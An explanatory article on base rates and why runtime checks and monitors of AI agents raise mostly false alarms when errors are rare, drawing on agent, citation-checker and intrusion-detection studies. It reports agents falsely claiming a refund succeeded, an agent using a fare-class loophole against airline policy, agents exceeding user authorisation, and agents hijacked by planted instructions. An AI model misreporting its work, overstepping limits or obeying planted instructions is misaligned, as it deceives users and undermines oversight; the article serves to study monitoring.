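# Base rates and the precision of runtime checks when model errors are rare

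## What a runtime check decides and how its errors are counted

A runtime check inspects an AI agent's output while the agent is still working, and accepts or rejects it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which let it search databases, move money, edit files or send messages. Developers add runtime checks because agents make mistakes, and some of those mistakes, such as a wrong payment, are hard to reverse. The checks also reject some good work and accept some bad work. The share of rejections that are correct depends on how common errors are, so when errors are rare, even a very accurate check can raise mostly false alarms.

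### One run, and where to check it

The simulated customer-support desk in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) is a convenient example. A customer wants a refund on an order. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure: verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy for the item, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and reply. Each model output or tool call is a step, and the whole sequence for one task is a run.

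Suppose the order came to €120 and the policy deducts a 10% restocking fee, so the eligibility tool authorises €108. An agent that refunds €120 has made an error. Under Mohammadi's definition, an agent that refunds the correct €108 without ever confirming eligibility has also made an error. The refund tool executes both payments, as a real payment service would.

A developer can put a check at several points in this run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes checks on the incoming request, on the arguments and results of a tool call, and on the final reply. It advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) classifies checks by whether they run before, during or after execution. A check on the final reply can block the message but not the refund,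 which has to be blocked by a check on the refund call. If the check reads only the reply, it also can't detect a skipped eligibility test, because the reply is the same with or without the test.

### Rules, monitors and judges

The simplest kind of check is a deterministic rule, code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) uses one that recomputes the total an agent states from the tool results the agent received. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) uses 25 rule-like gates for an in-car assistant. One blocks any identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. Another rejects the claim that all the windows are closed if the agent never called the tool that closes them. Rules cover only what somebody thought to write down. None of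 the eight rules in Mohammadi's baseline checks the text of the reply, so they always let an invented promise to the customer through.

A statistical monitor scores behaviour. Dubey's learns from healthy runs alone what the next step normally looks like (its wording, the model's certainty about its own words, the tool it calls) and then measures how far each new step departs from the prediction. It keeps a running total,

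S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ),

where z_t is the standardised surprise at step t and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. One mildly odd step soon fades from the total. A steady drift builds up until the total crosses an alarm level. Scoring a step takes about 200 microseconds.

The remaining kind is the model judge, a language model asked to decide whether an output is correct. It can be used for questions that no rule covers, such as whether a reply resolves the complaint, but each check requires a model call and the verdict can vary.

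These kinds of check make different errors. On one set of runs, Dubey found that rules on stated totals caught 60% of failures and rejected none of 63 good runs, while the monitor caught 54% and rejected 11 of the 63. On another sample, a judge running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, caught 55% of failures and rejected 5% of the good items. It caught every case in which the agent had drifted off its goal but only 18% of those with corrupted tool results, whereas the monitor caught every failure of the latter kind. Developers therefore tend to combine them. In the in-car system, firm findings from the rules are final, and a model judge may only confirm or discard the doubtful ones.

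### After the verdict

Each rejection triggers a response that takes time or money, even when the rejection is a false alarm. Bouchekir and colleagues send the rejected draft back to the model for revision with the findings attached. Their whole system used 362,000 tokens per attempt and 19 seconds per turn, compared with 82,000 tokens and 3 seconds for the benchmark organisers' baseline. Dubey restarts the run from its last fact-gathering step. OpenAI's guardrails library by default blocks an offending tool call and lets the agent continue, but a developer can set it to halt the run instead. In Claude Code, a programming agent, the agent usually responds to a block by looking for a safer route or asking the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code switches to manual approvals, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

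When a check misses an error, the output goes ahead with the error in it. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone through when the database holds no record of it. The customer believes the matter is closed, so nobody looks again until the money fails to arrive. Advani calls this kind of mistaken report false success. It accounted for 45% of failed runs in a set of airline tasks and 47% in a set of retail tasks.

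### The two-by-two table

Every item a check inspects is either wrong or correct, and the check either rejects or accepts it, which gives four possible outcomes. The invented example below has a log of 10,000 agent steps, 1% of them wrong, and a check that rejects 95% of the wrong steps and accepts 90% of the correct ones.

| | Check rejects | Check accepts | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step is wrong | 95 (true alarms) | 5 (misses) | 100 |
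| Step is correct | 990 (false alarms) | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

All the basic rates are ratios of these cells.

| Rate | What it divides | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| Base rate, π | wrong steps / all steps = 100 / 10,000 | 1% |
| Sensitivity | wrong steps rejected / wrong steps = 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Specificity | correct steps accepted / correct steps = 8,910 / 9,900 | 90% |
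| False-reject rate | correct steps rejected / correct steps = 990 / 9,900 | 10% |
| Precision | wrong steps rejected / rejected steps = 95 / 1,085 | 8.8% |
| Alarm rate | rejected steps / all steps = 1,085 / 10,000 | 10.9% |

People most often confuse the false-reject rate with one minus precision. Both have the 990 false alarms as their numerator. The false-reject rate divides them by the 9,900 correct steps, which gives 10%, the chance that the check rejects a given correct step. One minus precision divides them by the 1,085 rejected steps, which gives 91%, the chance that a given alarm is false. An engineer who hears "10% false positives" and expects nine in ten alarms to be real has mistaken the first rate for the second.

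Only the bottom row of the first table can be filled in directly from the log. The other rows require a label for each step, which is a verdict from a source other than the check on whether the step was actually wrong. Without labels, the alarm rate is the only figure in the list that an operator can determine.

Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from a single row of the table, so adding more correct steps of the same sort changes neither. Precision combines the rows, so it changes with the base rate. For this reason, Mohammadi, whose test set of 400 runs contains 300 faulty ones, reports sensitivity and specificity first and warns that precision on such a set does not predict precision in deployment. Sensitivity and specificity can also vary, because a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A developer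 therefore cannot in general carry them over from one agent to another.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Many checks compute a score for each item and reject the item if its score is above a threshold. The score might be the monitor's running total, a judge's stated probability of error, or the share of judges who vote to reject. A lower threshold catches more wrong items but also rejects more correct ones.

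To choose that threshold, Dubey records the highest score in each of a set of healthy runs and picks the level that only a chosen fraction β of the runs exceed. If β is 5%, about one in twenty later healthy runs should set off an alarm, provided that they resemble the runs used to set the threshold.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a check's sensitivity on the vertical axis against its false-reject rate on the horizontal axis, with a point for every threshold. A check that rejects nothing sits at the bottom left, a check that rejects everything sits at the top right, and one that rejects at random lies on the diagonal between them. The curve of a useful check bends towards the top left. The check in the table above has a fixed threshold, so it is a single point, with a false-reject rate of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.95.

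Advani reports three settings of a lightweight text classifier that separates false successes from true ones. The last column below follows from the other three columns. Alarm rate times precision, divided by sensitivity, gives a base rate of about 7%. Dividing the false alarms by the remaining 93% gives the false-reject rate.

| Alarm rate | Sensitivity | Precision | False-reject rate (derived) |
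|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 15% |

Each row down the table corresponds to a lower threshold and a point further right on the curve. The middle row also shows, on real data, how much the choice of denominator matters. Half of all alarms are false, but the classifier rejects only about one in twenty good runs.

A common summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. Advani's classifier reached 0.83 on tasks it had not trained on, and the best model judge reached 0.64. The area is a crude measure because it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use, where a check would reject half of all good work.

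Sensitivity alone doesn't show how often a check rejects clean runs, so a report needs a curve, or at least a pair of numbers. One of Mohammadi's judges, an 8-billion-parameter model, caught 99% of faulty runs but also rejected all 100 clean ones. A 14-billion-parameter model, told to check every step, caught 86% and rejected none of the 100, although with so few clean runs its true false-reject rate could be as high as 3.6%. The eight rules also had a false-reject rate of zero, but only because the script that produced the clean runs satisfies every rule by design.

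### What counts as one item, and what counts as wrong

These rates are meaningful only once the unit being counted is fixed. The unit can be a step, a final output or a whole run, and the base rate changes with the choice. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label every step in 1,000 agent runs. About half of the 250 runs from τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, failed. In the failed runs 48% of steps were wrong, and in the successful ones 8%, which works out at roughly 30% of all steps. The same logs therefore have a base rate near 50% if the unit is a run and near 30% if it is a step. These are hard tasks, and weaker models produced some of the runs, so a rate of 1% per step describes a much more reliable agent. Some successful runs also contained wrong steps, so "the task failed" and "some step was wrong" are different labels for a run.

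Counting errors by step still requires deciding which steps are wrong. When an agent makes a mistake and then builds on it, Fan and colleagues count every dependent step as wrong until the agent corrects itself or moves on to something unrelated. One early mistake can therefore add several wrong steps to the log, but if a check had halted the run at that mistake, the later steps would not have happened. Fan and colleagues also label reasonable steps that lead nowhere as neutral, such as opening a valid link that turns out to be dead. A check that can only accept or reject has no neutral category, so whoever labels the steps must decide whether to count these as right or wrong.

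The definition of "wrong" can move the base rate even further. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) scored agents on retail tasks twice, once by whether the task came out right and once by whether the agent had also followed policy, reported its data truthfully and respected the user's wishes. The stricter count doubled GPT-5's share of wrong runs from 21% to 42% and raised Mistral Large 3's from 32% to 84%. That count relies on a model judge, and a human spot check confirmed about 89% of its findings, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the shift is far too large for the judge's errors to explain. In Advani's collection of 9,876 runs, the base rate is 17.5% if all 1,730 failures count as wrong and 6.2% if only the 616 false successes do.

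A definition can also be too strict. An unusual but acceptable output counts as correct, so a check that rejects it raises a false alarm. Mohammadi tested an extra rule requiring the tools in one exact order. The rule caught all 50 of the wrong-tool faults it targeted and rejected no clean runs. On runs by a live agent, however, it rejected 27 of the 47 that the original rules had passed. In many of those runs, the agent had merely escalated a case twice. But in 17, it had escalated without checking eligibility. Whether those 17 rejections are false alarms depends on whether the procedure requires that check when no money moves, which the owner of the procedure has to decide because more data cannot settle it.

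Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents before release, describes a harder case. Claude Opus 4.5 had to change a flight booking that the airline's policy did not allow it to change. It found a loophole, which was to upgrade the passenger to a cabin class whose tickets permit changes and then change the flight. The test marked this as a failure, but Anthropic considers it a better solution for the user. The airline might well call it a failure too. According to the guide, a good task is one on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict. That standard also suits the definition of an error, but it is hard to meet. Even with training and written rules, the annotators in Fan and colleagues' study agreed on 89% of steps.

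## Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

Even when everyone agrees which steps are wrong, the check in the example log raises 990 false alarms and only 95 true ones, so about one alarm in eleven is real. The check is 9.5 times as likely to reject a wrong step as a correct one. But correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so rejecting even a small share of them produces far more alarms than rejecting nearly all of the wrong ones.

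### From counts to a formula

The same calculation works with shares instead of counts. Write π for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false-reject rate. A share π × s of all steps is wrong and sets off the alarm, and a share (1 − π) × f is correct and sets it off anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

With the example's figures, the precision is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.099), or about 0.088. The formula is a case of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alarm given an error (the sensitivity) into the probability of an error given an alarm (the precision).

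Another way of writing it is easier to use in one's head. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives the odds that an alarm is real:

precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × s / f

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds that a step is wrong before the check runs, which here are 1 to 99. The second factor is the likelihood ratio, 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. Multiplying them gives 9.5 to 99, or roughly one real alarm for every ten false ones. Precision is these odds divided by one plus the odds.

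The odds form separates the agent's error rate from the check's ratio s / f. If two checks inspect the same steps, the one with the higher ratio has the higher precision at any base rate. But precision also depends on the base rate, so the same check can have a precision of 90% at one base rate and 9% at a much lower one.

### Changing one quantity at a time

Each row below changes a single figure in the example and leaves the rest alone.

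| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95 | 990 | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity rises to 1.00 | 100 | 990 | 9.2% |
| Specificity rises to 0.99 | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Specificity rises to 0.999 | 95 | about 10 | 91% |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 950 | 900 | 51% |
| Base rate falls to 0.1% | about 10 | 999 | 0.9% |

Raising sensitivity from 0.95 to 1 barely improves precision, while raising specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 makes about half the alarms real. For a given error rate, precision depends on the ratio of sensitivity to the false-reject rate, s / f, so doubling s does as much as halving f. But a sensitivity of 0.95 can rise by only about 5% before it reaches 1, whereas a false-reject rate of 10% can fall to 1% or even 0.1%. Improving sensitivity would help much more if the check caught only a fifth of errors.

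The last row shows that a better agent barely reduces the reviewers' workload. If a new model cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the check still raises about 1,009 alarms per 10,000 steps, nearly as many as before, and the reviewers find a tenth as many errors in them.

A developer can also start from the precision they want, p, and solve for the highest false-reject rate that allows it:

f ≤ s × π / (1 − π) × (1 − p) / p

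For a check with a sensitivity of 0.95, the limits are as follows.

| Base rate | Half of alarms real | 80% of alarms real | 90% of alarms real |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10.6% | 2.6% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.96% | 0.24% | 0.11% |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.024% | 0.011% |

As a rule of thumb, a sensitive check raises more false alarms than true ones when its false-reject rate exceeds the base rate of errors. For nine in ten alarms to be real, the false-reject rate has to be about a ninth of the base rate.

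Limits this low are hard to verify, let alone meet. Mohammadi's 100 clean runs, for instance, were too few to rule out a false-reject rate of 3.6% for the 14-billion-parameter judge. If 1% of runs were faulty, that judge's precision could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

Some deployed checks reach this range. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier that approves or blocks the programming agent's actions had a false-reject rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, so s / f is about 208. If one action in a hundred overstepped, roughly two-thirds of the blocks would be justified, but if one in a thousand did, only 17% would be. The sensitivity is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, but any value from 0.7 to 0.9 would keep the ratio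 between 175 and 225.

### The argument in computer security

In computing, the argument goes back to Axelsson's 1999 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Intrusion detectors are programs that read a computer system's logs and raise an alarm when they find signs of a break-in. Axelsson argued that the false-reject rate limits their usefulness far more than the number of attacks they can catch, which had been researchers' main focus.

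Axelsson's paper starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

The computer example uses a small imaginary site with a few dozen machines and users. Each day the site writes 1,000,000 log records and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who has other duties, handles the alarms.

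If the detector catches every intrusion but also raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, the officer sees two real alarms and one false one on an average day, a precision of about 66%. With a more realistic sensitivity of 0.7, precision drops to 58%. If the detector catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, a rate most engineers would call excellent, the officer sees 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected that the officer would soon start ignoring the alarms.

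Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on their exact values. With ten times as many intrusions, a false-reject rate of one in 1,000 would still leave precision at only 17%. The prediction about the officer is less certain. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its alerts are false.

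Axelsson's 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared the required false-reject rate of one in 100,000 with published test results. Several detectors had rates ten to a thousand times too high, so only between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. These included every detector that learns normal behaviour and reports departures from it. A few others came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to real sites, partly because the harmless traffic in the largest test may have been too uniform to provoke false alarms.

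### Checkers for invented references

Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and several groups have built automatic checkers to find these citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such checkers under one protocol, and its results show how precision falls when errors are rare.

The benchmark contains 2,526 bibliographic records, 1,036 of them valid and 1,490 faulty. The valid ones come mostly from machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2023. Kim and colleagues made most of the faulty ones from real records by swapping in another paper's authors, changing a word or two of the title, or attaching an identifier that leads nowhere. They had a language model write others, wrote some by hand to evade detection, and collected 108 from real incidents. The faults fall into 14 types. A real paper cited with the wrong conference counts as faulty, though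 not everyone would call such a reference invented.

The main comparison used 1,119 of the records and 13 checkers. Twelve were language models that judged each record without looking anything up. The other tested whether the record's digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code publishers assign to a paper, leads to a real page. The false-reject rates ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The table below shows six of the checkers, with their precision if 2% of references are faulty. The ratio column is calculated from the two columns before it.

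| Checker | Sensitivity | False-reject rate | Ratio s / f | Precision at 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 9.5 | 16.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 5.9 | 10.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 5.7 | 10.4% |
| DOI lookup | 0.218 | 0.043 | 5.1 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 2.0 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 1.3 | 2.6% |

Even the best of the 13 checks is wrong in five alarms out of six. The order follows the ratio of catch rate to false-reject rate, so the DOI lookup comes fourth despite having the fewest false alarms, because it also catches very little. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same ratio as the check in the running example, 9.5, so an alarm from either is equally strong evidence. At the same base rate, the two have the same precision, even though Gemini misses more than half of the faulty references and the example check misses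 one in twenty.

A rise in false rejects can also cancel out a gain in sensitivity. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 consult bibliographic databases, its sensitivity rose from 0.837 to 0.967, but its false-reject rate also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478, because the model tended to reject a reference as soon as one database had no match. Precision at a 2% base rate stayed at 4.0%. The group's rule-based tool reached 24.8%, and a two-stage version does better, but they developed the tool alongside the benchmark and treat its results as an upper bound. The absolute rates also need some caution. In one test, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-reject rate by 10 to 37 percentage points, although it hardly changed the ranking of the models. Rates also shifted between test dates.

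*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references and estimated the share that cite non-existent titles. By August 2025 that share was 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN, three servers where researchers post papers before publication, and 0.27% in the journal archive PubMed Central. A base rate of 2% is therefore about right for SSRN but five to ten times too high for the others. At arXiv's rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6's precision would be about 2%. However, the audit counted only non-existent titles, while the benchmark also counts a reference as faulty if it has a real title but lists the wrong authors. The base rate for that wider class must be higher, and the audited rates were still rising when the data ended.

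The audit faced the same base-rate problem. Its first database lookup failed to match 4.9% of references, but even on the worst server, less than half that share were invented. Most of the failures therefore had to be false alarms, caused by things like web pages and badly extracted titles. Even after further rounds of matching, Zhao and colleagues didn't assume that any particular unmatched reference was invented. They measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before language models came into wide use, which gives a total but doesn't show which references were invented.

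A smaller study did try to identify them one by one. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, started with 113,588 references in papers on computing education. Their software flagged 1,278 whose author lists disagreed with the publisher's records and 239 whose titles it couldn't find. Manual sorting cut these to 464 candidates, and a careful search for each confirmed 30 as fabricated, which is 6% of the candidates and 2% of the flagged references. Precision depends on the definition of an error here as much as it did for agent steps. Denny and colleagues required proof of fabrication, so a reference that merely left out a co-author counted as a false alarm. Of the 1,278 references flagged for their author lists, 225 had a real error in the list, so the software's precision at detecting faulty author lists was about 18%.

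### What a balanced test set hides

Claude Sonnet 4.6's alarms are much more precise on its benchmark than they would be where errors are rare. The test set had 606 faulty records and 513 valid ones. With a sensitivity of 0.916 and a false-reject rate of 0.161, the model rejects about 555 of the faulty records and 83 of the valid ones, so 87% of its alarms are real. In 10,000 references of which 2% are faulty, the same two rates give 183 true alarms and 1,578 false ones, a precision of 10.4%. Precision falls because the prior odds of a fault drop from a little better than even to 1 to 49.

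Benchmark designers have good reason to include so many errors, because doing so lets them measure sensitivity more precisely. If only 2% of those 1,119 records had been faulty, there would have been about 22 faulty records, and the margin of error on the sensitivity would have been around 12 percentage points either way. With 606 faulty records, it is about 2 points. But the common summary scores from such a set are misleading, each in a different way, when read as forecasts of performance in use.

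Accuracy is the share of all items that the check judges correctly. Sonnet's accuracy falls only from 88% on the benchmark to 84% at a 2% base rate, while its precision falls from 87% to 10%. When errors are rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on how a check treats correct items. A check that accepted everything would be 98% accurate at that base rate. In the running example, it would be 99% accurate, compared with 90% for the real check.

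F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, 2ps / (p + s). Because it includes precision, it depends on the base rate. Sonnet's F1 is 0.893 on the benchmark but would be 0.19 at a 2% base rate. F1 on the balanced benchmark can also rank checkers in the wrong order. Rejecting every record in the test set gives an F1 of 0.70. DeepSeek-V3.2 comes close to rejecting every record and scores 0.727, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.627. At a 2% base rate, Gemini's F1 would be 0.24 and DeepSeek's 0.05.

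The area under the ROC curve ignores the base rate, so it is the same (0.927 for Sonnet) however rare the wrong items are. But when 2% of items are wrong, the false-reject rate must be below about 2% for half the alarms to be real. That range is only the leftmost fiftieth of the curve's horizontal axis, so a check can have a large area under the curve and still perform badly there.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found this in detectors for AI agents. An agent is hijacked when instructions planted in something it reads, such as an email, redirect it to an attacker's goal. The detectors examine the record of tool calls after a session to identify hijacked sessions. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven published evaluations. In test sets that contained both normal cases and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies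 made up between 16% and 86% of the set, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

In their own tests, one simple detector had an area under the curve of 0.879, which most readers would take as good. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each real one. In another test, they gave the same released monitoring prompt to Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had to judge whether the agent's latest action served a goal that the user never set. Both versions caught close to 90% of hijacked sessions, and their areas were almost identical, at 0.930 and 0.934, so comparing areas would give no reason to prefer either. But the Llama version rejected 17.3% of harmless sessions and the Claude version 3.8%, so at a 2% attack rate their precision would be 9.6% and 32%.

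Using a realistic base rate in the formula corrects much of this problem, provided that the sensitivity and false-reject rate still hold outside the test, which they may not. The first detector rejected 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of a group chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were from the hard group. A false-reject rate is an average over the correct items in the test, so a developer needs to know what those items were before applying the rate elsewhere.

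### When a miss costs far more than a false alarm

Precision doesn't account for the harm a missed error would do, so a check with low precision can still be worth using. A bank might gladly investigate eleven alarms to stop one wrong transfer. Kim and colleagues recommend a sensitive checker, despite its false alarms, when missing a fabrication is much worse than investigating a false alarm, or when human reviewers will later filter the alarms.

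Reviewing every alarm can be reasonable even when most are false, as the running example shows. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each of the 1,085 alarms, the work takes about 90 hours, or 57 minutes for every error found. That is worthwhile if the errors are wrong payments of several thousand euros, but not if they are misplaced commas. The choice of threshold can take this trade-off into account directly, as discussed later. The same number of steps picked at random would contain about 11 errors, compared with 95 among the flagged steps. Of the 8,915 steps that the check accepts, only 5 are wrong, so the error rate in unreviewed work falls from 1% to 0.06%.

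*A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes a case where the organisers knowingly accepted many false alarms. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions that year. Its automatic reference checker often flagged genuine references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people therefore checked every paper with a flagged reference. The organisers rejected a paper only after confirming that a reference was fabricated, and its authors could appeal. A false alarm took up the organisers' time but didn't get a paper rejected. False alarms do even less harm in Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic, each one causes a single retry.

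Both arrangements work because a false alarm does not directly cause damage. If the conference had rejected every paper the checker flagged, or if every block had ended the agent's run, false alarms would have harmed people, however serious a missed error might be. In the example log, halting automatically after each rejection would interrupt correct work 990 times to stop 95 errors.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays alert, an assumption that worried Axelsson. Before Claude Code had its automatic check, it asked users to approve commands and file changes. They accepted 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic reported that in later tests, including a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, the automatic check matched or beat manual review on every measure. These users were approving prompts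 in the middle of other work, and a dedicated reviewer may do better. But if reviewers who have grown used to false alarms dismiss half of the real ones, the sensitivity of check and reviewer together falls from 0.95 to below 0.48. Low precision was justified as a way to avoid serious misses, but the check and reviewer would then miss more than half of the errors.

This defence doesn't work for checks whose alarms carry almost no information. DeepSeek-V3.2's precision of 2.6% is barely above the base rate of 2%, so a reviewer who picked references at random would do nearly as well. Some smaller models that Kim and colleagues tested rejected more than 95% of all records, and their alarms were no better than random picks. If a miss is so serious that even these alarms deserve a look, then the accepted items deserve one too, and the check saves no work. Dubey found a similar problem with the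 statistical monitors on ordinary runs, where the agent had invented only three figures and the monitors caught one. A version recalibrated for the same conditions still rejected 36% of healthy runs, and Dubey declined to count detections at that false-alarm rate as evidence that the monitors were fit to deploy.

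## How several checks combine over a run

An agent's run has many steps, and a developer often has several checks to apply to them. If any rejection stops the run, every extra step or check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a second check must confirm each rejection, false alarms become rarer, but how much rarer depends on whether the two checks make the same mistakes.

### Stopping at the first rejection

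Take a clean run, meaning one in which all k steps are correct, and a check with false-reject rate f that inspects every step. The check accepts a given step with probability 1 − f. If its verdicts are independent of one another, it accepts all k steps with probability (1 − f)^k, so the chance that it interrupts the run is

1 − (1 − f)^k

The check in the running example has an f of 0.10, so it interrupts about 88% of clean 20-step runs (1 − 0.9^20). At an f of 0.01, it interrupts 18%. To interrupt only 5%, it needs an f of about 0.0026 (1 − 0.95^(1/20)). The middle columns below give the share of clean runs interrupted.

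| Steps in the run | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | Highest f that keeps the share at 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39% | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 0.05% |

The last column is close to 5% divided by the number of steps. The same arithmetic applies when several checks inspect one step, so five checks on each of 20 steps give 100 chances of a false alarm. Even at the 0.4% false-reject rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier, a third of harmless sessions with 100 tool calls would have at least one call blocked by mistake.

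The formula assumes that verdicts within a run are independent, but they probably aren't. For example, an unusual order can make every step of a refund look odd. Suppose a tenth of clean runs look odd in this way, and the check rejects 55% of their steps but only 5% of the steps in other clean runs. Its average false-reject rate is still 10%, but it interrupts 68% of clean runs instead of 88%. If all the verdicts within a run were identical, it would interrupt only 10%.

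Correlation leaves the total number of false alarms unchanged. A clean 20-step run still has two on average, but the awkward runs average 11 and the others average one. Correlation helps a developer who halts each run at the first alarm, but not a reviewer who reads every alarm. Whatever the correlation, the share of clean runs interrupted can't exceed k × f, so at a false-reject rate of 0.25% per step, at most 5% of clean 20-step runs are interrupted.

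### Precision per step and per run

Suppose the 10,000 steps of the example log make up 500 runs of 20 steps each. If the errors are independent, 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18% of the runs contain at least one wrong step, so the base rate is 1% per step but 18% per run. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) also counts a run as failed when at least one step fails. It notes that nobody can compute this quantity while the agent is working, because that requires the true label of every step.

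The check raises an alarm in about 90 of the 91 faulty runs and in 359 of the 409 clean ones. Precision per run is therefore 20%, compared with 8.8% per step. But 18% of all runs are faulty, so an alarm barely raises the probability that a run is faulty. The ratio of sensitivity to false-reject rate is 9.5 for a single step but only 1.1 for a run. The next table shows the results for lower false-reject rates, with sensitivity held at 0.95.

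| False-reject rate per step | Clean runs with an alarm | Faulty runs with an alarm | Precision per step | Precision per run |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 88% | 99% | 8.8% | 20% |
| 1% | 18% | 96% | 49% | 54% |
| 0.26% | 5% | 96% | 79% | 81% |

An alarm in a faulty run may also flag a correct step. If the developer halts each of the 500 runs at its first alarm, about 450 runs stop early, but only 39 of them stop at a real error. The other faulty runs stop at a correct step, usually before the error happens.

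Errors also tend to cluster, because an agent that makes a mistake often builds on it. If the 100 wrong steps came in groups of five, only 20 of the 500 runs would be faulty, a base rate of 4%. The check would still interrupt 88% of the clean runs, and its precision per run would be about 4.5%, lower than its precision per step. A developer therefore needs to know how the errors are grouped to work out the base rate per run from the base rate per step.

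### Letting evidence build up

A check can add up evidence over the run and reject only when there is enough, instead of judging each step separately. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this that limits the share of successful runs the check ever rejects. The method works with the step scores of any existing check, such as a model judge's stated probability that the run will succeed. The developer chooses the limit, α, which applies to the whole run.

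The method weighs two explanations of the scores seen so far: that they come from a run that will succeed, or from one that will fail. After step t it computes

M_t = p_fail(scores up to t) / p_success(scores up to t)

where p_fail and p_success are the probabilities (strictly, densities) of that sequence of scores in failing and successful runs. M is the likelihood ratio from the odds form, applied to the whole history of scores. It starts at 1, and each new score multiplies it up or down.

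Suppose a check marks a step as suspicious 30% of the time in failing runs and 10% of the time in successful ones, regardless of what happened earlier in the run. Each marked step multiplies M by 0.30 / 0.10 = 3, and each unmarked step multiplies it by 0.70 / 0.90, or about 0.78. Three marked steps bring M to 27, and two unmarked steps then lower it to about 16.

The method rejects the run when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a limit of 5%. In a successful run, the average multiplier in this example is 0.10 × 3 + 0.90 × 0.78 = 1. M therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with €1 and can't go into debt. If the gambler had more than a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20, a plan to leave at €20 would bring in more than €1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Ville's inequality is the general form of this bound.

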